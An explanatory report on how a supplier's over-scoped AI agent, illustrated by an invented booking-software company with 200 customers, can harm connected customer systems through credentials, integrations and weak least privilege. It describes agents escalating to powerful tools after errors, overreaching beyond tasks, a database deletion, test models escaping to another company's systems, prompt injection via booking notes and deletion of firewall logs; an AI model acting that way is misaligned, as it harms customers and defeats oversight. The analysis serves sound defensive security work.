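# The blast radius of a supplier's badly scoped AI agent in its customers' connected systems

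## What does it mean for a supplier to run an AI agent in systems its customers depend on?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal and chooses its own steps. Suppliers, meaning companies that sell software or IT services, run agents on the systems that hold their customers' data, for jobs such as answering support tickets, correcting records and installing updates. Their customers are other organisations, many of which could not open for business if the supplier's system went down. An agent's access often covers many customers at once. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or break-in can affect.

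### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding or a harness, makes it an agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists an agent's components as a model, tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is any operation the model can request, such as searching a database or sending an email. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of authority. The objective is usually stated in ordinary language. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example "minimise downtime for this server".

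*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work in a loop. The harness sends the model the request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool to use. The harness calls that tool and sends the result back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model or the harness marks the job as finished. The main difference from an ordinary script is that nobody has written the sequence of steps in advance.

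The same document is a draft that Kasselman and colleagues wrote for the body that sets internet standards, and one of that body's working groups has since adopted it. Under the draft, the model must never have access to the credentials, and the harness should keep them and attach them to each call. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, since a model that has never seen a key cannot reveal it, but it does much less to prevent bad decisions. If the model requests a harmful deletion and nothing else checks the request, the harness sends it with a valid key.

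### Accounts, keys and tokens

Staff log in with personal accounts, but programs generally log in with a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines as an account typically used by an application rather than a person. A program that logs in this way can reach everything the account has permission to reach, so an agent started under an old service account immediately has every permission the account accumulated for earlier programs.

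An account and its credential are different things. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares them to a person and the person's papers: someone may hold both a passport and a driving licence, but only the licence authorises driving. When a company replaces a leaked key, the account stays the same and may still have too many permissions and no one in charge of it.

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a fixed string of characters that the program sends with each request to another program's interface (the API). Kasselman and colleagues advise against using API keys for agents because the keys tend to stay valid for a long time, are awkward to replace, and carry no information about who is using them. Ted Shorter, chief technology officer of the security company Keyfactor, calls them "effectively just 'fixed passwords'" in IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger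 issue of outdated security* (2026).

An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's or an organisation's behalf without having their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She could give the printing service her password, but it would then have to store the password, could open everything in her account, and would keep that access until she changed the password, which would also lock out every other service she had given it to. Under OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. That server issues the printing service a token, a string that stands for specific permissions for a set period, and the photo site checks the token at each request.

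The standard allows an access token to be narrow and short-lived but does not require it. An application can ask for wide permissions, and a busy user can approve them. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. This gives the application standing access, which is permission that stays active between tasks.

A user can delegate some of their own authority to an agent, or the agent can have its own identity and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues point out that both kinds of authority are fixed when issued, and that the part of the agent that plans its steps cannot see how much authority the agent has.

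The credentials give access to tenants and integrations. A tenant is one customer's separated share of a system that serves many customers. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure* distinguishes tenants from users. An accounting program may have forty users at one firm, who together form a single tenant. An integration is a standing connection through which two organisations' systems exchange data or commands. For example, an integration can automatically copy a booking made on one company's website into another company's accounts, using a stored key or token.

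### Three arrangements

A supplier's agent can come into contact with a customer in three different ways, which people discussing "third-party AI risk" often treat as one.

In the first case, the agent works on the supplier's own estate, meaning all the systems, accounts, networks and data that the supplier runs, including its customers' data. An agent that tidies a shared database is one example. The customer has usually granted the agent no permissions, cannot turn it off, and may not know that it exists. The customer's protection depends on how the supplier has set up the agent and separated customers from one another in its systems.

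In the second, the agent acts inside the customer's systems, using access that the customer has delegated. Managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, have worked this way since long before agents. The customer can, at least in principle, see the connection, and can cut it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, makes whoever operates the agent platform largely responsible for securing the service and keeping tenants separate, while the organisation using it must decide which data and applications the agent may reach. The danger is that credentials accumulate on the supplier's side. Customers of Salesloft Drift, a sales-chat product, had deliberately connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In 2025 attackers broke into Drift and used the tokens from those connections to get at data in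 Salesforce, as IT Brew recounts.

In the third arrangement, an employee connects an AI tool to a work account by clicking "allow" on a permission screen. The customer organisation has no contract with the supplier, and its security team may well never have heard of the product. The break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts other companies' websites and applications, began this way. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that a Vercel employee used a tool from a small company called Context.ai. Context.ai said in its statement that "Vercel is not a Context customer". Attackers who had broken into Context.ai's systems appear to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds its email and documents. They took over the employee's account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems, where they obtained credentials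 belonging to a limited number of Vercel's customers.

In the Vercel case, the harm passed through two suppliers, and the second supplier's customers had no relationship with the first. In both this case and the Drift case, people stole credentials and used them, so neither shows an agent making a bad choice. Both cases are still good evidence about the connections, because an agent that holds the same token can reach the same systems.

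### A booking-software supplier with 200 customers

The running example is an invented company that sells booking software to 200 customers, among them dental practices, driving schools and small hotels. Each customer is one tenant. Booking records sometimes contain errors, such as a duplicate appointment or a room with a departure date before its arrival date. Staff used to fix these by hand, but an agent now does it, with the goal "find and repair faulty booking records".

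The agent runs under a single service account, with one credential that is valid for all 200 customers at all hours. The supplier's engineers understandably set it up this way because faults can occur at any customer, and 200 separate credentials would have been a nuisance to manage.

That account gives the agent access to the main database, where it can read, change and delete bookings. The agent can also read the backups, because a repair sometimes requires yesterday's version of a record, but the same permission lets it overwrite them. The account also has access to systems that the supplier does not own, because it can use the tokens or keys that the booking software stores for each customer. These connect to a payment service, which takes deposits and pays refunds, an email service, which sends confirmations, and the customer-record system, where the business keeps its clients' names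 and histories.

An agent that only edits rows in the supplier's database can still move money and send messages in the name of a dental practice, because the software reacts automatically when a booking changes. A cancellation triggers a refund, an email to the client and a new entry in the customer-record system. The agent in this example runs on the supplier's own systems, as in the first arrangement, but the software's integrations give it much of the reach of the second.

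A single repair probably requires permission to read and change a few of one customer's booking records for a few minutes. An agent is mis-scoped when the limits on it (which systems, actions, customers, networks and times, and for what purpose) do not match its task, usually because they are too wide. The booking agent is mis-scoped in nearly all these respects. The Australian Signals Directorate gives smaller examples, including a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The job requires two read-only tools, but with a common older type of token the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can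 open.

Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *least privilege*, describes the core of the rule as the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks. The rule is decades older than AI agents and is easiest to apply when someone can list the necessary actions beforehand. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put to the public the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict.

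Blast radius means everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before the need for a new authorisation stops it. OpenAI's guide distinguishes the surface an agent can reach, the harm still possible with controls in force, and the most serious effect the agent can complete before a person or system has to make another decision. In the guide's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the confidential records it has already read may still leak by another permitted route. The booking agent can use its account to affect all 200 customers without a second decision, so its blast radius includes everything it can reach.

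### Error, overreach and takeover

Such an agent can cause harm in three ways. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks on a model, including planted backdoors, from harm that an uncompromised model does by itself. It helps to divide the second group into doing the right task badly and doing something that was never part of the task. All three may cause the same damage, such as a few thousand missing bookings, but each requires different measures to prevent it.

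The agent may make a mistake while doing its assigned job in the right system, with no attacker involved. For example, it might read day-first dates as month-first and "repair" several thousand appointments that were already correct. For this kind of error, the most important safeguards are checks on the agent's changes and a way to undo them.

The agent may overreach by going beyond its task. The booking agent, which the supplier asked only to repair bookings, might trace a recurring fault to a hotel's customer-record system and use the stored token to change the settings there. The change may be technically correct, but the hotel never asked for it. OpenAI's guide gives a milder example, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it, although signing contracts is not part of its task. The vendor and the amount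 may both be within its payment limits. Withholding the authority for such actions, or requiring someone's approval before the agent can use it, helps in these cases, whereas better accuracy would not.

An outsider may also take over the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. For example, the outsider could type instructions into the notes field of a booking, and the agent would obey them when it read the note while looking for faults. An intruder can also steal the credential and log in to all 200 customers' records directly, which no improvement to the model would prevent.

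## Why does an agent with credentials, network access and a goal count as a privileged actor?

Security teams call an account or a person privileged if they can do things that ordinary users cannot, such as changing other people's records or altering a system's settings. The booking agent's service account was therefore already privileged when only scripts used it. An agent makes the same account more dangerous because it may use permissions that the scripts did not.

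### One credential, four holders

Suppose the supplier has to remove a duplicate booking at one of the hotels, and the database blocks the deletion because a deposit has not cleared. The credential's holder could still remove the booking by forcing the deletion through the database's administration tool, or by overwriting the hotel's records with yesterday's backup.

A fixed script would log the error and go on to the next booking. It would never use the administration tool, even with permission, unless its programmer had written a step that uses it.

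A service account does nothing by itself, so the risk depends on the program that logs in with it. If the supplier replaces a script with an agent and keeps the account, the account's list of permissions won't show the change.

A human contractor might well think of using the administration tool, since contractors often improvise and clients pay them partly for that. But a contractor who sees an uncleared deposit knows that somebody's money is involved, can phone the hotel, and may lose the contract by guessing wrong. Contractors also work more slowly than an agent, so a bad habit takes a while to do much damage.

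An agent can look for another route, as a contractor can, but it does so at the speed of a script. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with its example of a lapsing subscription. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager, and conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules, but an agent is likely to try to pay.

### What each ingredient adds

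An agent's credentials determine what other systems will let it do, and it often has more of them than anyone intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the access an agent gets from the machine it runs on, such as keys stored in the machine's settings or the right to run commands. An agent can also act through other programs' permissions. Goel describes a development agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, that can start automated jobs outside it. Those jobs have credentials for live systems, so the agent can cause changes to those systems even when the sandbox works as designed.

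Network access determines which systems the agent can contact. A stored key to a hotel's customer-record system is useless to an agent whose server cannot connect to that system. Network access also determines whether the agent can send data out, and OpenAI's guide warns that combining this ability with access to sensitive data creates a path for disclosure. A booking agent that could connect only to the database might still ruin 200 customers' records, but it would find it much harder to leak them.

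The goal influences which of the permitted, reachable actions the agent tries. A goal such as "Find and repair faulty booking records" neither mentions nor excludes backups or refunds. A programmer writing a script decides in advance whether the job includes them, whereas an agent's model decides during the job, often just after an error message.

Goel tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools. One task required only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs the agent used a far more powerful tool that runs operating-system commands. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an agent may choose a more powerful tool than its task requires without an attacker prompting it.

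### The argument from unused permissions

The main argument for treating agents as privileged actors begins with the claim that most accounts hold far more permission than they use. The excess did little harm because nobody used it, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may use it. The evidence for these claims varies in quality.

Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege cites one finding that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many permissions. The two findings come from very different kinds of study.

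The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations using the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft compared the permissions that identities (people or programs with accounts) held with those they used. Microsoft found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and that programs and other non-human identities used under 5% of theirs.

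Microsoft was selling a product for managing permissions, and the report invites readers to request a trial. The report does not explain how the 500 assessments came about, so they may not represent companies in general. The percentage also depends on how finely a platform divides its permissions. Microsoft counts more than 40,000 across the three platforms and says over half of identities hold all permissions to all resources. Someone with all 40,000 would have to use 400 different permissions to reach 1%. The figure is good evidence that companies grant administrator rights too freely, but it does not mean 99% of the permissions are dangerous.

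*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022), an academic study, covers 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects. A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as testing new code, that GitHub runs when something happens in a project. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the project's code unless the developer said otherwise. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, contained a line setting their permissions, and the study counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

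This figure therefore measures how many developers left a default setting alone, and the lesson for suppliers is that almost nobody narrows a wide default. Koishybayev and colleagues did not observe which permissions the workflows used. They selected projects where an automated GitHub account had been active, which favours projects whose workflows change things, so some of the 99.8% presumably needed part of their write access. The data end in July 2021.

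Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with Cyera, gives newer figures for office workers, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data. Oso sells tools for managing agents' permissions, so it too benefits from an alarming number. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* adds that workers who took any action used about 17% of their permissions. Much of the gap between 4% and 17% must come from accounts that did nothing.

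According to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*, the security company Permiso found in 2022 that companies selling cloud-security checks used 11% of the permissions granted to them. This is the figure closest to this report's subject, because these suppliers work inside their customers' systems.

None of these studies used a representative sample, and their percentages are not comparable. Their findings do agree in direction, though, and the first claim seems safe to make.

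The second claim is only partly true. Oso attributes the lack of harm from excess permissions to people moving slowly and using their judgement. Scripts don't use spare permissions either, because nobody programmed them to. Excess permissions therefore did little harm by accident, but they did plenty through theft, because an intruder with a stolen credential has every reason to try everything it opens.

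The third claim has some direct experimental support. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated office and computing tasks. Each task gives an agent six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have wider authority or bypass safeguards. In one task, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel form, write directly to the employee database, or change every company directory at once with master credentials. The ordinary tools return a temporary error when the agent first tries them, much like the hotel booking that would not delete.

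Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The best three, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and switched after trying two in 35 tasks.

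In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models and also ran three smaller models with the errors switched off. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked, and used one prematurely in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. Llama-3.1-8B showed no change, partly because it often called tools that did not exist after an error.

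The repeat also showed that the original measure can understate how readily agents use powerful tools. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7.9%, generally because it reported the errors and stopped. It completed 19.9% of the tasks, so a supplier that wanted its bookings repaired might find that caution frustrating.

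These were simulations, the models were not the newest available, and a later version of Claude labelled the tools. The results still support the third claim, though the rate depends heavily on the model. Even a low rate can matter at a supplier's scale. If the booking agent met ten such errors a day and needlessly used a powerful tool in 5% of those cases, it would do so in some customer's records about once every two days.

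### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its excess authority because someone asks it to. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone leads into using its authority for a person who lacks it. This can happen without an attacker, or even bad intentions.

Suppose the supplier lets customers' staff flag faulty bookings with a short note. A receptionist at a driving school wants to remove duplicate booking 4471 but types 4417, which belongs to a guest at one of the hotels. The booking software would not let the receptionist delete that booking directly, because a driving-school login covers only the driving school. But the agent reads the note and requests the deletion, and the database accepts the request because the agent's credential is valid for all 200 customers. The deletion triggers a refund and an email to the guest.

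The database correctly checked whether the agent was allowed to delete booking 4417. The deletion should have depended on the receptionist's permissions, but the database could not check those because the request did not include the receptionist's identity.

Goel describes the same problem inside a large company. An agent that helps developers runs under the company's own credentials, so a developer who has no access to a piece of code can ask the agent to fetch it. The problem predates agents. Koishybayev and colleagues demonstrated it with an add-on for GitHub workflows that had no authority of its own. The workflow running the add-on could change the project, and the add-on used that permission to install a new workflow.

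Getting an ordinary program to misuse its access usually takes some knowledge of how it handles input. An agent takes requests in plain language from anyone whose words reach it, so it is easier to misdirect, whether by accident or on purpose.

### A valid credential and an authorised purpose

Systems normally check who a credential belongs to and whether that account may perform the requested action, but rarely what the action is for. OpenAI's guide says an access request should also establish on whose behalf the agent is acting, for what purpose and within what bounds.

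For decades, access systems worked without recording the purpose of a request because it could be found elsewhere. A script's purpose is fixed in its code, which the people who approve it can read. A contractor knows the purpose of the work, and the contract states it. An agent's purpose is a sentence such as "find and repair faulty booking records", which the payment service never receives. When a refund request arrives with a valid key, the payment service cannot determine whether the refund is part of a repair, a side effect of one, or the result of a misunderstanding.

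The purpose of an action can also be hard to establish afterwards, particularly if agents and staff share accounts, because an organisation that cannot tell who acted is unlikely to work out why. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human* gives the main finding of a January 2026 survey with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. The company Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact share deserves some caution.

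### Is the risk new?

Some writers think this is an old problem. Cosgrove (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion article, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one under tight limits. Goel also concludes that many of the risks come from excessive permissions and inherited authority rather than from new kinds of software flaw.

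People who blame excessive permissions rather than the AI model are right about a good deal. If the booking agent's credential had covered one customer at a time, the receptionist's typing error could not have affected the hotel, whichever model the supplier used. Removing the excess permissions would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen credential. In an IT-Online article, Nicolas Blank, chief technology officer of NBConsult, points out that a company that pauses its AI projects still has the excessive permissions and has only delayed an agent's use of them. Blaming the permissions also keeps responsibility with the people who set them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, interviewed for IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, rejects talk of "rogue" models on similar grounds. On this view, a model that uses unexpected means to carry out a badly worded task is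 still doing what people set it up to do.

But the argument is mostly about how much damage is possible, and risk also depends on how likely the damage is. A script that has never used the administration tool has practically no chance of using it tomorrow. The ToolPrivBench results suggest that some models are more likely than not to use it after an ordinary error. The supplier's expected losses are therefore higher with such a model than with the script, even though both have the same permission.

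Agents can also combine permissions in ways that nobody reviewed. Blank gives the example of an identity that can read several data sources, call management tools and retrieve passwords, with each permission approved separately. If a reviewer approves 40 tools one at a time, those tools still form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless. A script's reviewer needs to consider only the combinations in its code, but an agent may use any of them.

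An agent can also go beyond the access it inherits. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised by Blank, models in a security test exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The test was unusual because, as Lorica notes, OpenAI had switched off safety filters for it. Suppliers have not previously had to expect their own software to do what human intruders have long done.

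Improvisation also weakens a standard remedy for excess permissions. Microsoft advised companies in 2023 to trim permissions to match past activity, and to track the "predictable behavior patterns" of programs. This works well for a script, which needs the same permissions from month to month. An agent's history is a poorer guide, because a single unfamiliar error can lead it to a tool it has never used. If the supplier has removed access to that tool, a legitimate repair may fail, but keeping access leaves the agent with the excess permission.

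## How does an agent's scope come to be wrong?

Excess scope usually builds up from small decisions about accounts, files and deadlines, often made by different people. Few suppliers intend to give an agent more authority than it needs. An agent's scope consists of seven limits: identity, resources, actions, customers, network, time and goal. The table compares the scope one repair requires with the scope the booking agent has.

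| Limit | What one repair requires | What the booking agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, with a record of who asked for the repair | A service account that older scripts also use |
| Resources | Booking records and a read-only copy of yesterday's version | The live database, the backups and every stored token |
| Actions | Reading a booking and correcting it | Reading, changing, deleting and overwriting |
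| Customers | The one with the faulty booking | All 200 |
| Network | The database and the service that runs the model | Any address on the internet |
| Time | A few minutes | All hours, with no end date |
| Goal | Which faults to repair, by what means, and when to stop and ask | "Find and repair faulty booking records" |

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), least privilege also means that an agent's scope should change with its task. An agent should need explicit authorisation for wider access, rather than simply inheriting it from permissions assigned at deployment. The booking agent, by contrast, has the same scope whether it is correcting one date or doing nothing.

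### Identity

An agent with its own account can have permissions that fit its job, but agents often borrow an account or inherit a person's permissions. Suppose the supplier's operations manager creates the booking agent from an administrator account. The agent inherits the right to reset passwords and change invoices, neither of which it needs to book repairs. If the manager moves to another department, the company will probably reduce the manager's access but forget to reduce the agent's. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* warns that the usual procedures for staff who join, move or leave do little to control agents. Its author works for JumpCloud, which sells identity management software.

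Other agents come with software a company already uses. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of Slack Code, which lets people bring a coding agent into a conversation on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent inherits Slack's permissions, so a decision, perhaps made years ago, about who could join a channel now also affects what the agent can do.

The same article reports that only about 282 of roughly 1,280 outside products containing AI used single sign-on, the central login through which a company usually controls access. The figures appear to come from Reco, which sells security for agents. A security team is less likely to know about a product outside the central login, though such a product doesn't necessarily have too much access.

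A shared account is also hard to shut off. If three old scripts share the booking agent's account, the supplier cannot lock out the agent without stopping the scripts too.

### Resources

According to Salesforce's *6 Ways To Ruin a Perfectly Good AI Agent*, which draws on live deployments of the company's agent product, builders who are unsure what data an agent will need often give it everything "just to be safe". This is most common among builders who don't know the data well.

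An agent can also gain access nobody meant to grant when people leave credentials in files it can read. TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions sent it to a settings file for one access token. The file also contained passwords for live systems and a token for the internal personnel system. The assistant opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later found a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the settings stored on the computer and exposed more passwords.

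The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product detected the case. The case shows a gap in the rule that the harness should keep credentials away from the model. The harness can protect the keys it manages, but the model still sees any key in a file it opens. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, run by 1Password, which sells password management. About a quarter of the developers surveyed said they wrote credentials directly into scripts or settings files.

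Tokens that work on both test and live systems cause a similar problem. Most software companies keep a test copy of their product, where mistakes harm nobody. If the supplier's hosting company issues one token for the whole account, that token gives access to both the test copy and the live product, and only the agent's instructions restrict it to the test copy. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that an agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS deleted the live database after guessing that its command would affect only the test system.

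Jarmak (2026) makes a similar point about backups in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The operator may think of the backups as separate from the live data, but if one credential opens both, the access system lets the same account change both.

### Actions

The booking agent needs permission to read a booking and correct it, but platforms rarely offer permissions that precise. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth typically authorises a kind of operation, such as transferring money, when the task requires only a specific one, such as transferring $100 to Bob. An agent that only needs to correct a departure date may therefore also be able to change the price and the client's email address.

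An administrator may struggle to tell which of two permissions grants less access. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In one task on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's services, an agent must list and create permission grants, and either of two permissions is enough. One gives access to 355 endpoints, the addresses where a program can request an operation, and the other to 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege rating, 4 out of 4, so an administrator who relied on the rating would see no difference.

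Sometimes an agent could use either of two permissions, and neither is narrower in every respect. An agent that needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across 27 services. The first is worse if the agent makes a mistake, and the second is worse if it leaks what it reads.

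Xu found no single smallest choice of permissions for 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and about 3% of the Google ones. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures don't show how often working agents face this problem. Letting a model choose may not solve the problem. When six leading models chose among sufficient permissions, another option matched or beat their choice on every measure of risk in 22.1% of 1,708 cases.

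An agent can also have more influence than its own permissions suggest. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data itself but still have authority to approve someone else's access.

### Customers and network

The agent should be able to reach only the records of the customer whose booking it is repairing. The booking software limits each customer's staff to their own records, but the agent's service account connects directly to the database and bypasses that limit. If the agent misreads a date format, it can alter records at all 200 customers in one run. If it could access only one customer at a time, someone might notice the problem after the first customer's records were altered.

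Managed service providers face the same risk with their internal agents. ITPro points out that these agents may connect to tools with privileged access across many customers' accounts.

The booking agent's network limit should allow connections only to the database and the model service. Engineers often leave the whole internet open because an agent may need to download software or look something up, and its work can stop if an address is missing from the approved list. Open access lets the agent send customers' data anywhere, read instructions planted by strangers and act on systems unrelated to its job. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test agent that published a malicious package to a public software library. The package then ran on 15 real systems.

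### Time

Access for a trial often becomes permanent. Suppose the booking agent began as a two-week trial with three hotels. A new account would have required a security review, so the engineer used an existing service account that happened to cover all 200 customers. The shortcut was reasonable for two weeks while the engineer watched every repair.

The trial went well, and the supplier turned the agent on for everyone. The account worked, so nobody reconsidered it. Over the following months, the engineer left, and staff gave the agent new jobs and the permissions to do them. By the time an auditor asked who was responsible for the account, nobody knew which permissions the agent still needed, and removing any of them might have stopped repairs that customers relied on.

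ITPro describes the same pattern, in which a pilot's original token stays active after the project goes live. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people open permissions to solve one problem and "then forget to go back and lock those permissions down".

In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers said they gave agents persistent access. But expiry dates can also cause trouble. One network administrator surveyed said a major outage happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew.

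An agent can also keep permissions longer than it needs them within a single job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of a task. If the list of permitted files is fixed, the agent can still change that file after the step is finished.

A related mistake is to check authorisation only when the agent starts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers are tempted to give agents a wide set of tools and credentials at the outset because agents are valuable for their flexibility. If the booking agent's authorisation is checked only when it starts at eight, and a hotel withdraws permission at noon, the agent will keep changing the hotel's records.

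### Goal

An agent given the goal "find and repair faulty booking records" could delete every faulty booking, because the goal rules out no method and deletion would leave no faulty records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming. A better goal for the booking agent would list the faults it may repair and the fields it may change, and require it to ask a person whenever a deposit is involved.

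Advice differs on how to write such goals. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. Salesforce considers long lists of prohibitions unreliable, because nobody can foresee every case and because naming a forbidden act can draw the model's attention to it. It prefers to tell the agent what to do instead, such as passing refund requests to a person.

Salesforce's advice seems better for everyday wording, although a few prohibitions on disastrous actions take little effort to add. Either way, the goal is the weakest of the seven limits because the model has to interpret it and may get it wrong. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of its access.

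### The guidance from six national cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers many of these mistakes. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the paper's release on 1 May. CISA wrote the paper with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

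The agencies divide the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from letting someone steal or imitate its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor setup, such as start-up checks that nobody repeats or weak separation between agents.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions.
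- Structural risks come from connections among agents and tools, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when people cannot work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an invented organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors:

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluates these permissions only at the initial deployment.
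2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and thereby gains the agent's excessive privileges.
4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The agent has become a confused deputy.
5. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. This delays detection.

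The attacker needs only a weak point in a tool that nobody considered important. A reviewer who judged that tool by its own function would probably have rated it low-risk, even though it could influence an agent with access to the organisation's money. If the agent could only have prepared payments for someone else to approve, the same break-in would have done much less harm.

In the example for design risks, an organisation uses an agent to handle customer support tickets. It adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker takes the component over. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so it makes account changes that should each have required a new check. Weak separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

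As an example of behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs updates and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the record of network traffic, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how mistakes can combine but not how often they do. They also deal mainly with damage inside one organisation, so they are less helpful on the customer limit, the limit that matters most to a supplier with 200 customers.

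The agencies most firmly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The booking agent would not qualify, because it can read dental patients' appointments and trigger refunds. Limiting it to listing suspected faults for staff to repair would remove much of the danger, but the agent would still read sensitive records.

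Companies already use agents for far more than this. The agencies themselves say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Salesforce suggests that its customers build agents to troubleshoot technical problems, change orders and manage appointments. In 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents said their agents could access sensitive information.

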